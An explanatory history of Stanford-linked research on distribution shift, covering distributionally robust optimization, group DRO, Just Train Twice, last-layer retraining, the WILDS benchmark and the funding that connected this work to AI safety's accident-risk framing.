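# From WILDS and distributionally robust optimization to holistic evaluation of foundation models at Stanford

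## What distribution shift is and why safety researchers took it up

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is used on. Almost every working model faces some of it, because nobody can gather training data from every hospital, country or user the model will serve. It can greatly reduce accuracy. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a standard image classifier to spot tumour tissue in lymph-node slides from a few hospitals. It correctly classified 93.2% of small patches of those same slides that were held out of training, but only 70.3% of patches from a different hospital's slides. Guessing would score 50%. Tumours look much the same in both places, so the most likely cause of the drop is that laboratories stain their slides differently.

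Between 2018 and 2022 a group of Stanford researchers around the computer scientist Percy Liang built training methods and benchmarks for shifted data, and then turned to foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They set up the Center for Research on Foundation Models and in 2022 released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmark that scores language models on many tasks and by several measures besides accuracy. Robustness, which had been the whole subject of the early work, became one of several measures in HELM. The main question in this history is which of the early concerns went into the broad evaluation, which ones the researchers dropped for a stated reason, and which disappeared without explanation. Several years of later evidence now bear on whether the stated reasons were good.

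### What an average hides

A training distribution describes which examples could appear in the training data and how likely each one is. The test distribution does the same for the cases that come after training. The ordinary way to train a model, empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the parameters θ that minimize the average loss on the training examples, where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as predictions get worse. With n training pairs of an input x and a label y, ERM minimizes (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y). This makes sense if future cases come from the same distribution. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new cases from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on cases from a different one.

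Koh and colleagues treat the data for a task as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions of the world, and distinguish two kinds of shift. In domain generalization, none of the test domains appeared in training, as with the new hospital. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appeared in training, but in different proportions. Real applications often mix the two. For example, a classifier that learns land use from satellite pictures taken before 2013 and then has to label pictures from 2016 onwards has no training examples from the later years, and has far more examples from some regions than from others.

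Subpopulation shift does the most damage when a model has picked up a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a well-known dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where contradictions tend to contain words like "never". A model can score well by looking for such words, but it will then do badly on contradictions that lack them.

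For images they built their own dataset, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A model trained by ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but 60.0% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. A group of 56 is about 1.2% of the data, so a model could get the whole group wrong and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. Getting 60% of the group right lowers the average by about half a point, which is easy to miss. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

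Apart from fairness to the group's members, worst-group accuracy matters because it limits how far overall accuracy can fall under subpopulation shift. Overall accuracy is a weighted average, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₘaₘ, where each a is the accuracy on one group and each w is that group's share of the data. Subpopulation shift changes the shares but not the accuracies, so overall accuracy can't fall below the lowest group accuracy for any mix of the groups. The ordinary average holds only for the training mix. If half the photographs in some deployment came from the worst Waterbirds group, accuracy could not exceed 80%, even if the model classified all the others correctly. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to minimize the worst loss over a set of possible distributions. In group DRO, the form that Sagawa and colleagues studied, that set is all the mixtures of some predefined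 groups.

The floor on worst-group performance holds only if the groups are named in advance and the distribution of cases within each group stays the same. A new hospital breaks both conditions, so progress on subpopulation shift does not necessarily carry over to domain generalization.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned existing image and text networks instead of training new ones from scratch. This split between pretraining and fine-tuning became more important as models grew. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model is trained on a large, broad collection of data, such as text from the web, usually by predicting missing or upcoming words. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of one task, which changes the model's parameters. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The user writes the task into the input as an instruction, often with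 a few solved examples, and the model continues the text with an answer. Fine-tuning and prompting are both forms of adaptation, the step that turns a general model into one that does a particular job. Distribution shift is easier to identify for a fine-tuned model, because it has a training set for its task and one can check whether a given hospital is in it. A prompted model has only its pretraining data, which may cover much of the public web and which developers often keep private, so it is hard to say what counts as out-of-distribution.

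### How an old statistical problem became accident risk

Machine-learning researchers had worked on distribution shift for years before anyone called it an AI safety problem. It joined the standard list of safety problems in June 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) included it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as one of five research problems they thought ready for experiment. The team came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford. Jacob Steinhardt, the Stanford author, was also publishing with Liang at the time.

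"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, cases where a designer had a task in mind but the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. It sorts the problems by what went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, so that a robot knocks over a vase because its instructions don't mention vases. Or the objective may be right but impractical to check often. Robustness to distributional shift belongs to a third group, in which the objective is right and the system would behave well if its beliefs were accurate, but it learned from too little data or the wrong data. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. If it was trained in factories, it may use chemicals too harsh for an office, and if it has no experience of pets, it may try to wash one with soap.

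Amodei and colleagues worried less about lower accuracy than about failures that nobody notices. They had seen speech recognizers trained on clean recordings transcribe noisy ones badly but with high confidence. A medical classifier with the same flaw could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no one sends the case to a doctor. An autonomous agent might overload a power grid because it is confident of a shortage that doesn't exist. If the safety check is itself a trained model, such as one that judges whether a route is clear, it may fail on the same unfamiliar input that causes the main system to fail.

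In their formal statement of the problem, a model learns from one distribution, p, and then works on another, q, for which there is little or no labelled data. The aim is that the model often performs well on q and that "it knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. A model can meet either goal without the other. It might be fairly accurate on q but give no warning of its errors, or be wrong on most of q but flag every case. Group DRO and WILDS mostly pursued the first goal. The second is closer to calibration, the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right.

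The remedies then on offer were all partial:

- One can assume that only the inputs shift, while the relation between input and label stays fixed, and re-weight each training example x by q(x)/p(x). The weights become wildly variable unless p and q are close. The assumption is also untestable without labels from q, which for a safety method is a serious fault, since it can fail silently too.
- One can make weaker assumptions, about parts of the distribution only, and try to estimate a model's error rate on q from unlabelled data. This could work even where the model does not, because the right output is then simply a high estimate of error.
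- One can train on many distributions and hope that a model that does well on all of them will do well on a new one. One of the authors had seen this work in speech recognition. They added that anyone who takes this route should test the model on distributions quite unlike the training ones.

The last of these is the nearest to what the Stanford group later did, with its datasets divided into hospitals, regions and users.

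*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) deliberately focused on problems shared by safety research and reliability engineering. It argued that talk of superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals had become needlessly speculative, and that accident risk was better approached through practical problems in current systems. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, made the same case to a general audience, arguing that the concerns should be grounded in real machine-learning research. The link to larger dangers is an extrapolation. As systems gain autonomy and control more of the world directly, the same failure does more harm and leaves people less chance to correct it. That seems reasonable, but *Concrete Problems* argues for it without measuring it. The paper also says that systems that only give recommendations to people have limited power to do damage, and most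 of the models in the Stanford shift benchmarks, which label pictures or predict the star rating of a review, are roughly of that kind.

Later work kept the classification anyway. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, included distributional shift among its problems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, again including Steinhardt, made robustness one of four headings for the whole field. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still repeated the 2016 list. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), however, matches each of three original problems to a real deployment and argues that the technical definitions miss important parts of what went wrong.

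### The grants to Liang's group

Liang's work on distribution shift received AI safety funding early on. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave him $255,160 for a project called "Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness". The grant was part of a programme backed by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from advanced AI. Most of the programme's projects were due to start by September 2015, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, so the proposal probably predates *Concrete Problems*.

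The abstract, reproduced in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, reads like a plan for the next five years of research. It criticizes the "tacit assumption that training and test conditions are similar" and proposes minimax optimization, or training against the worst case, to get models that suit any target distribution in a "safe" family. This is essentially distributionally robust optimization, though the abstract doesn't use that name. The abstract also proposes methods to detect failure while a system is running and fall back on something safer. Liang more bluntly told Marquart (2018), in *Transparent and Interpretable AI*, that average accuracy is "not a good interface for AI safety", because it is unclear what anyone should do with a system that is 80% reliable. A system asked how many painkillers to take should say so if it is unsure.

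The larger award came from Open Philanthropy in May 2017, after a $25,000 planning grant that March. It provided $1,337,600 over four years to support about three graduate students and roughly a fifth of Liang's research time. Open Philanthropy's write-up, *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, lists four topics: resistance to adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a model), verification that a system does what its designers intended, models that are aware of their own uncertainty, and the use of natural language to specify goals. Distribution shift is not among them. Liang planned to start with some subset of the four. Open Philanthropy disagreed with him about which directions were most promising and decided not to settle the matter in advance. It wanted technical progress, more young researchers and a more established field, and an open agenda was enough for those purposes.

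Open Philanthropy renewed its support in November 2021 with $1.5 million over three years, which Good Ventures' *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* describes as being for "AI safety and alignment". After that the stated purposes turn to evaluation. In April 2023 came $250,000 for HELM, to pay for an additional engineer. A later grant of $2,937,000 went to a benchmark of the hacking abilities of language-model agents, also under Liang, and it exceeds the two general research grants put together. (Open Philanthropy has gone by the name Coefficient Giving since November 2025.)

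The open agenda allowed for work on distribution shift. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, and Sagawa and colleagues (2019) both credit "an Open Philanthropy Project Award", almost certainly the 2017 one. The 2018 paper treats the choice of what to minimize as a question of distributive justice, following the philosopher John Rawls, and the 2019 paper appeals to equity and to the unreliability of spurious correlations. Neither relies on catastrophic risk as a justification. The funder explicitly linked this kind of research to safety in August 2021, when it gave Robin Jia of the University of Southern California $320,000 for research on adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution generalization "as a means to improve ...", in the words of Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness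 Research*.

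## Training for the worst-off group, 2018 to 2021

Training a model for the worst case requires deciding which cases count. In an early grant proposal, Liang referred only to a "safe" family of target distributions. In 2018 his group used a very broad family, consisting of every distribution within some distance of the training data, which didn't require knowing who the users were or how they differed. By 2019 they had switched to mixtures of a few named groups. Much of what they and others learned over the next few years concerns how much it helps to know these groups, and at which stage a developer needs to know them.

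### Every distribution within a given distance

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, developed the theory of the broad version. They minimize the loss under the worst distribution Q that stays close to the training distribution P:

min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)], for all Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ

E_Q is the average under Q, D measures how far Q is from P, and ρ is the largest value of D allowed. The Qs within this limit form a "divergence ball" around P. A common choice for D is the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared difference between q(x, y)/p(x, y) and 1. Every Q in the ball reweights examples that P can already produce. If a new hospital's slides have stains that never occur under P, no Q in the ball includes them, however large ρ is. So this kind of DRO addresses subpopulation shift but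 not domain generalization.

A maximum over infinitely many distributions looks hard to compute, but it has an equivalent "dual" form with only one extra number, η. For the chi-squared ball it is

min over η of { C · √(E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²]) + η }

where (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't, and C is a constant that grows with ρ. Examples with a loss below η drop out of the objective, and the square gives the largest losses the most influence. Training for the worst distribution in the ball therefore means training on whichever examples the model currently gets most wrong.

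A limiting case, conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α, is the average loss on the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of examples and 2.0 on the other 10%. Its average loss is 0.29. Its CVaR is 2.0 at the 10% level and 1.05 at the 20% level, because half of the worst 20% of examples have a loss of only 0.1. Any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data has an average loss no higher than the CVaR at level α, so nobody has to list the subpopulations.

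Robust training can do worse than ERM when the data don't shift. In one simulation, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on 100 examples and then rotated the true boundary between the classes. ERM had the lowest average loss when the boundary stayed put, and the most robust model had the lowest when it had moved a long way. Larger balls also need more data. For the chi-squared ball, the guaranteed error shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n examples, so halving it takes four times the data. For one of the larger balls they tested, it shrinks only as 1/∛n, so halving it takes eight times the data.

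They also had no general rule for choosing ρ or the divergence. One of their two suggestions was to tune both on a small sample from a subpopulation known to do worse than average. This is sensible, but it requires some of the group knowledge that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

### When badly served users leave

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto and colleagues used the chi-squared ball for a service that retrains on its own users' data. If a group has λ users in one round, it has λ·ν(R) + b in the next, where R is the group's average loss, ν(R) is the fraction of users who stay at that loss, and b is the number of newcomers. A group that gets poor results shrinks and so contributes less data. ERM then gives it less weight, and its results get worse.

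This can happen even when the groups start out equal. Suppose a model has to predict a single number, half the users want −1, the other half want +1, and the loss is the distance between the prediction and what each user wants. With equal groups, 0 does as well as any other answer. If the first group gains one more user, the ERM answer jumps to −1. The researchers also simulated a classifier for two groups that began with the same size and similar accuracy. In most ERM runs, one group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds. With DRO, it stayed at about 80%.

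The developer needs to know only a lower bound α on the smallest group's share, not who is in the minority. A ball of radius (1/α − 1)² is large enough to contain each group's own distribution, so the worst-case loss over the ball is at least as high as any group's loss. The radius is 16 for a smallest group of 20% and 81 for one of 10%. With balls this large, the bound can be very loose, though it is tight if the members of each group have similar losses. If a group that does well on average has a small tail of terrible losses, DRO will focus on that tail and may do little for the group that is worst off on average.

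They tested DRO with people on a text autocompletion task. They trained simple next-word models on 366,361 tweets, in varying proportions of African-American and Standard American English, and had 1,000 crowdworkers retype tweets with the models' help. DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with slightly worse results for the majority. However, the crowdworkers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing, and "retention" came from a survey question about whether they would keep using the system. The experiment supports the idea that DRO can help a minority it can't identify, but the researchers simulated the rounds of leaving and retraining from the survey answers rather than observing a real user base over time.

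Hashimoto and colleagues considered DRO unsuitable for decisions on loans, criminality or admissions, because the high-loss minority it finds may not be the group that has suffered discrimination. High-loss examples can also be mislabelled or planted by an attacker, and DRO gives them extra weight, whereas classical robust statistics discards them as outliers.

### Why the ball does little for classifiers

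Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) raised a more basic objection in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, whose final version appeared at the same 2018 conference as the autocomplete study. They proved that for classification, DRO over a divergence ball tends to produce the classifier that is best for the training distribution, which ERM is already designed to find.

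A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so at test time each example has a loss of 0 or 1. The worst distribution in the ball shifts weight from right answers to wrong ones. All wrong answers are equally bad, so only their total share matters. Under CVaR at the 10% level, a classifier that is wrong on 5% of examples has a worst-case error of 50%, and one that is wrong on 6% has a worst-case error of 60%. The first ranks higher even if all its errors fall on speakers of one dialect while the second spreads its errors evenly. Hu and colleagues proved that, for divergence balls in general, ranking classifiers by worst-case error gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error, unless the worst-case error has already reached 100%.

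Training uses a smooth loss instead of counting errors, so DRO and ERM can produce different classifiers, though the difference may not be useful. They showed that any solution DRO reaches is also a solution of ERM with a steeper loss function, which penalizes large errors more. A steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers without targeting any particular distribution shift. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, DRO produces the best classifier for the training distribution. The objection is weaker for restricted models, where a steeper loss can move the decision boundary in a helpful direction. That may be why DRO worked in Hashimoto's simulation, which used a linear classifier. The objection doesn't apply to regression, which uses the same loss for training and testing.

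Hu and colleagues attributed the problem to the freedom to reweight every example separately. They proposed having the user sort the training data into groups and allowing only the groups' proportions to change. It then matters which groups the errors fall in, because a classifier that fails on one group does badly when that group becomes common. On a census dataset, the error after the worst permitted change in class proportions was 19.1% with the grouped method, compared with 30.4% for both ERM and divergence-ball DRO, though grouping raised ordinary error by 3.4 points. On a satellite-image dataset with the same kind of shift, however, ERM did as well as the grouped method.

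*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports the same pattern on an income-prediction task, where worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM, 3% for DRO without groups, and 56% for group DRO.

### How group DRO weights the groups

Sagawa and colleagues took up named groups in 2019 and applied them to large neural networks. Each of their groups combines a label with an attribute that the model should ignore, such as "waterbird" with "land background". This makes four groups for the birds and the celebrity faces, and six for MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs with its misleading negation words. The objective is

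min over θ of max over g of E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

where E_g is the average over group g. As with accuracy, the worst single group sets the limit for every mixture. During training the developer has to know each example's group. The finished model doesn't need it.

An obvious way to train for this objective is to find the group with the highest loss at each step and work on that one. An earlier group DRO method for language models did so, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm changes the emphasis gradually. It keeps a weight q for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

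1. Pick a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, the step size is 1, and, for simplicity, both groups are updated at once. The weights become 0.5 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.61 and 0.5 × e^1.0 ≈ 1.36. Dividing by their sum, 1.97, gives about 0.31 and 0.69. If the losses didn't change, a second step would give 0.17 and 0.83. The second group would then have about five times as much influence on the model as the first, which should bring its loss down. The weights stop changing when the losses are equal. With a smaller step size, the weights change more slowly. At 0.1, the first update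 gives only 0.48 and 0.52.

The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the running time. Sagawa and colleagues proved that the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, if the loss is a convex function of the parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). A neural network's loss is not convex, so the evidence that the algorithm works for neural networks is experimental.

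Group DRO updates the group weights during training, though a developer could instead fix them at the start, in inverse proportion to group size. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights leads to the group DRO solution, but finding it requires solving the group DRO problem first. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a case with two data points in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting ends at 1.0.

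### A network with nothing left to learn

With ordinary settings, group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. The networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, are large enough to fit nearly every training example, including those in the smallest groups. Under ERM, training accuracy was at least 99.9% even in the worst group. If the loss is zero on every example, the average loss and the worst-group loss are both at their minimum, and the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by e^0 = 1, which leaves the weights unchanged. On CelebA, the dataset of faces, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% with either method. On MultiNLI it was 65.7% with ERM and 66.4% with group DRO. Group DRO did help on Waterbirds, where it raised worst-group test accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%.

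The models had therefore learned the minority examples in training but did badly on new examples of the same kind. Sagawa and colleagues stopped them from fitting the training data perfectly, either by ending training early or by using a much stronger penalty on large parameter values (an ℓ2 penalty, raised from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA). Either way, the model has to make some training errors, and the objective now affects which groups they fall in. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM still classified 97.6% of the training data correctly but only 35.7% of its worst group, while group DRO classified 97.5% of its worst group correctly. On test images, worst-group accuracy was 21.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO.

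So regularization (any such restraint on how closely a model fits its training data) made ERM worse for the minority and helped only when combined with group DRO. Some of the paper's comparisons therefore overstate group DRO's advantage. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 6.7% for ERM and 86.0% for group DRO, but nobody trying to improve worst-group accuracy would train ERM that way. A fairer comparison uses the penalty and stopping point that work best for each method on validation data, a separate set of examples for choosing settings. "Reweighted" here means trained with fixed weights inversely proportional to group size.

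| Test accuracy (%) | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Reweighted, average | Reweighted, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 63.7 | 95.1 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 47.8 | 92.9 | 83.3 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 64.8 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by about 28, 41 and 11 points, and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the two image datasets, fixed weights achieved most of the same gain. On MultiNLI they did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because they weighted the rarest group too heavily relative to the others.

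The Waterbirds result also depends on a correction for group size. Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a tunable constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the algorithm keeps reducing the small group's training loss after it has fallen below the other groups'. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but by only about one point on CelebA.

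### Why larger models did worse

If perfect fit was the problem, larger models might make it worse. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this with networks of increasing size in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. "Overparameterization" means making a model larger than it needs to be to fit all its training data. They trained the networks with fixed weights that favour small groups, a method that is simpler to analyse than group DRO. On CelebA, worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and above 60% for networks large enough to reach zero training error, although the larger networks had lower average error.

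Their explanation is that training tends towards solutions that memorize less. A model memorizes a training example when it fits the example through accidental details rather than a pattern that also holds elsewhere. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 training images show a bird on the "wrong" background, and that the bird is hard to make out in 200. A model that relies on the background has to memorize the 50 exceptions, while one that relies on the bird has to memorize the 200 unclear images. Both can reach zero training error, so training tends to favour the background, which requires less memorization. A small model can't memorize the 50 exceptions, and since they carry extra weight it can't ignore them either, so it has to rely on the bird.

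The researchers checked this on artificial data in which they controlled both features. When they replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group. For a simplified linear model, they also proved that with a large enough majority and a clear enough spurious feature, a sufficiently overparameterized classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, compared with one half for random guessing. Under similar conditions, a small model can keep its worst-group error below a quarter.

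The theory also explains why extra weight for the minority stops helping. When a linear model can separate the training data perfectly, logistic regression without regularization converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, and this boundary is the same whatever positive weights the examples have. Discarding data does change the boundary. In the example above, if only 50 of the 950 ordinary images are kept, a model that relies on the background must still memorize 50 exceptions, but one that relies on the bird must now memorize only about 20. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with extra weight for the minority. Average error was about 11% for both.

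This result was awkward for a field about to move to very large models trained on as much data as possible. Sagawa and colleagues suggested that low worst-group error might require giving up either the large model or the full dataset. But they studied models trained or fine-tuned for one task with a strong spurious correlation in its data, and they cited other work in which larger models were more robust to some kinds of shift. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) later proved that plain ERM faces a trade-off between avoiding a spurious correlation and doing well on the training distribution. Using the background improves a model's predictions as long as the data don't change.

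### Finding the groups from a model's mistakes

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. For online comments, that means labeling every demographic identity each comment mentions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues at Stanford, including Liang, tried to do without most of these labels in *Just Train Twice* (2021). Their method trains an ordinary model for a short time and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model on the same data with those examples repeated many times, up to 100 in some settings. A briefly trained model relies mostly on the spurious pattern, so its mistakes should include many of the cases where the pattern fails.

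On Waterbirds, images of waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the first model's mistakes, which include 87.5% of all such images. Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on this dataset from 72.6% with ERM to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. Across four datasets, it closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average, but less than half of it on MultiNLI.

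CVaR, which also needs no group labels, did much worse in the same experiments, improving on ERM by 3 points on Waterbirds and by almost nothing on MultiNLI. Both methods emphasize examples with high losses, but CVaR reselects them at every step, and on Waterbirds the selection alternated between the worst group and the others. When Liu and colleagues updated the list of mistakes in their own method every 10 or 20 passes through the data, worst-group accuracy fell below 78%. This fits the objection of Hu and colleagues, because a high loss alone doesn't show which group an example belongs to. A fixed list of one early model's mistakes is a better guide, at least on datasets with one dominant spurious pattern.

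Just Train Twice still needs group labels on the validation data, so someone has to suspect the spurious correlation before they can label it. When the researchers chose the method's settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than with their ERM models. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation images were enough, but with half as many, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%.

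### Simpler methods that come close

Two later studies examined how much of the improvement came from the algorithms. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) reran the main methods with 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, then chose among the combinations by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The simplest method they compared was discarding data until all groups were the same size and then training normally. The table gives worst-group accuracy. CivilComments is a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not.

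| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Equal-sized groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Balancing came within 1.7 points of group DRO on average and trained about seven times faster. I think the first row is more striking.

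ERM tuned for the worst group reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% in the 2019 comparison. Against this stronger baseline, group DRO's gain shrank from 28 points to less than 2 on Waterbirds, and from 41 to about 7 on CelebA. Just Train Twice barely improved on the tuned ERM.

MultiNLI is the exception, as it was for fixed weights in 2019. Group DRO beat every alternative on it by more than 8 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because negation words appear in only a small part of the data, so the model has to learn other features anyway, and balancing discards most of the examples it could learn them from. Group DRO can penalize a mild spurious correlation without discarding examples.

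They also tested choosing settings by average accuracy, without group labels for the validation data. Worst-group accuracy fell by about 15 points for both ERM and group DRO, and by 10 for balancing. They concluded that group labels matter most for choosing a model and less for training it, so much of the benefit came from measuring accuracy by group and acting on the result, which is possible with any training method. They asked whether these benchmarks represent a real problem, given that simple methods nearly solve them.

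In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that ERM models trained on Waterbirds could recognize the birds, but their last layer, which turns the detected features into an answer, gave too much weight to the background. One model classified 73.8% of its worst group correctly on ordinary test images and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. For a model that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background, the same change raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%.

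So Kirichenko and colleagues kept the rest of the network and retrained only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 74.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% for group DRO. The method needs group labels only for part of the validation data, and retraining takes minutes. But it depends on the network having already learned the useful features. In an artificial test where a simple digit predicted the label perfectly and the real task was to tell cars from trucks, the network had not learned the harder feature well enough for a new last layer to recover it. Most of the main experiments started from networks pretrained on large general datasets, although they found similar results in some cases without pretraining. If general pretraining supplies the features and a small balanced dataset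 corrects how the network uses them, there is less reason to design a special training objective for the whole network.

Later comparisons disagree on whether group DRO or last-layer retraining works better. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trained the features and the last layer on separate parts of the data and did consistently well against group DRO, which can overfit small groups. But *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected models better than last-layer retraining, though it took longer to train. Group DRO is still in use. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies it to clinical data, where the groups are the combinations of tests that patients have had.

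*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested existing methods on Waterbirds when the mix of species within the minority group also changed. Worst-group accuracy fell substantially for most of them. On CelebA, it fell by about 35% for one of the best methods after a similar change. These changes are still mild and artificial, and the researchers knew the datasets' spurious correlations in advance. Koh and colleagues built WILDS to test models on shifts from real use.

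## WILDS and shifts taken from real use, 2020 to 2022

Sagawa (2020) announced the first version of the benchmark, with seven datasets, in *WILDS v1.0 Release* in December 2020, and the 2021 conference paper had ten. Researchers could now check whether the methods that worked on Waterbirds also helped with data from a new hospital or a new camera, and the methods mostly did not.

### Why artificial shifts were not enough

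Many papers of the time studied distribution shift by recolouring handwritten digits, adding noise to photographs, swapping the backgrounds behind objects, or training a model on cartoons and testing it on photographs. Koh and colleagues think such tests are useful because an experimenter can change one thing at a time, but they object that robustness to one kind of shift often doesn't carry over to another. They cite earlier studies in which models that coped with corrupted images still did badly on images from a different dataset, and a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. Datasets with natural shifts had existed for years, in areas such as sentiment analysis and land-cover mapping, but few researchers still used them, partly because they were small.

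The WILDS datasets were chosen with specialists in each field and had to meet three conditions. The split between training and test data had to match a problem that people face in deployment. ERM had to do much worse out-of-distribution than in-distribution. The training data had to come from several domains, with each example labelled by domain, so that an algorithm could learn from the differences between them. No model can handle every conceivable shift, but one trained on slides from three hospitals, labelled by hospital, could learn that staining varies while the signs of a tumour stay the same.

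The table gives the results for ERM. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Task | Domains | Type of shift | Metric | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photo | Cameras | Domain generalization | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Find tumour tissue | Hospitals | Domain generalization | Average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
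| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment a cell received | Laboratory batches | Domain generalization | Average accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict a molecule's results in 128 lab tests | Molecular scaffolds | Domain generalization | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Locate heads of wheat | Places and times | Domain generalization | Accuracy, averaged over domains | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
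| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Identities mentioned | Subpopulation shift | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
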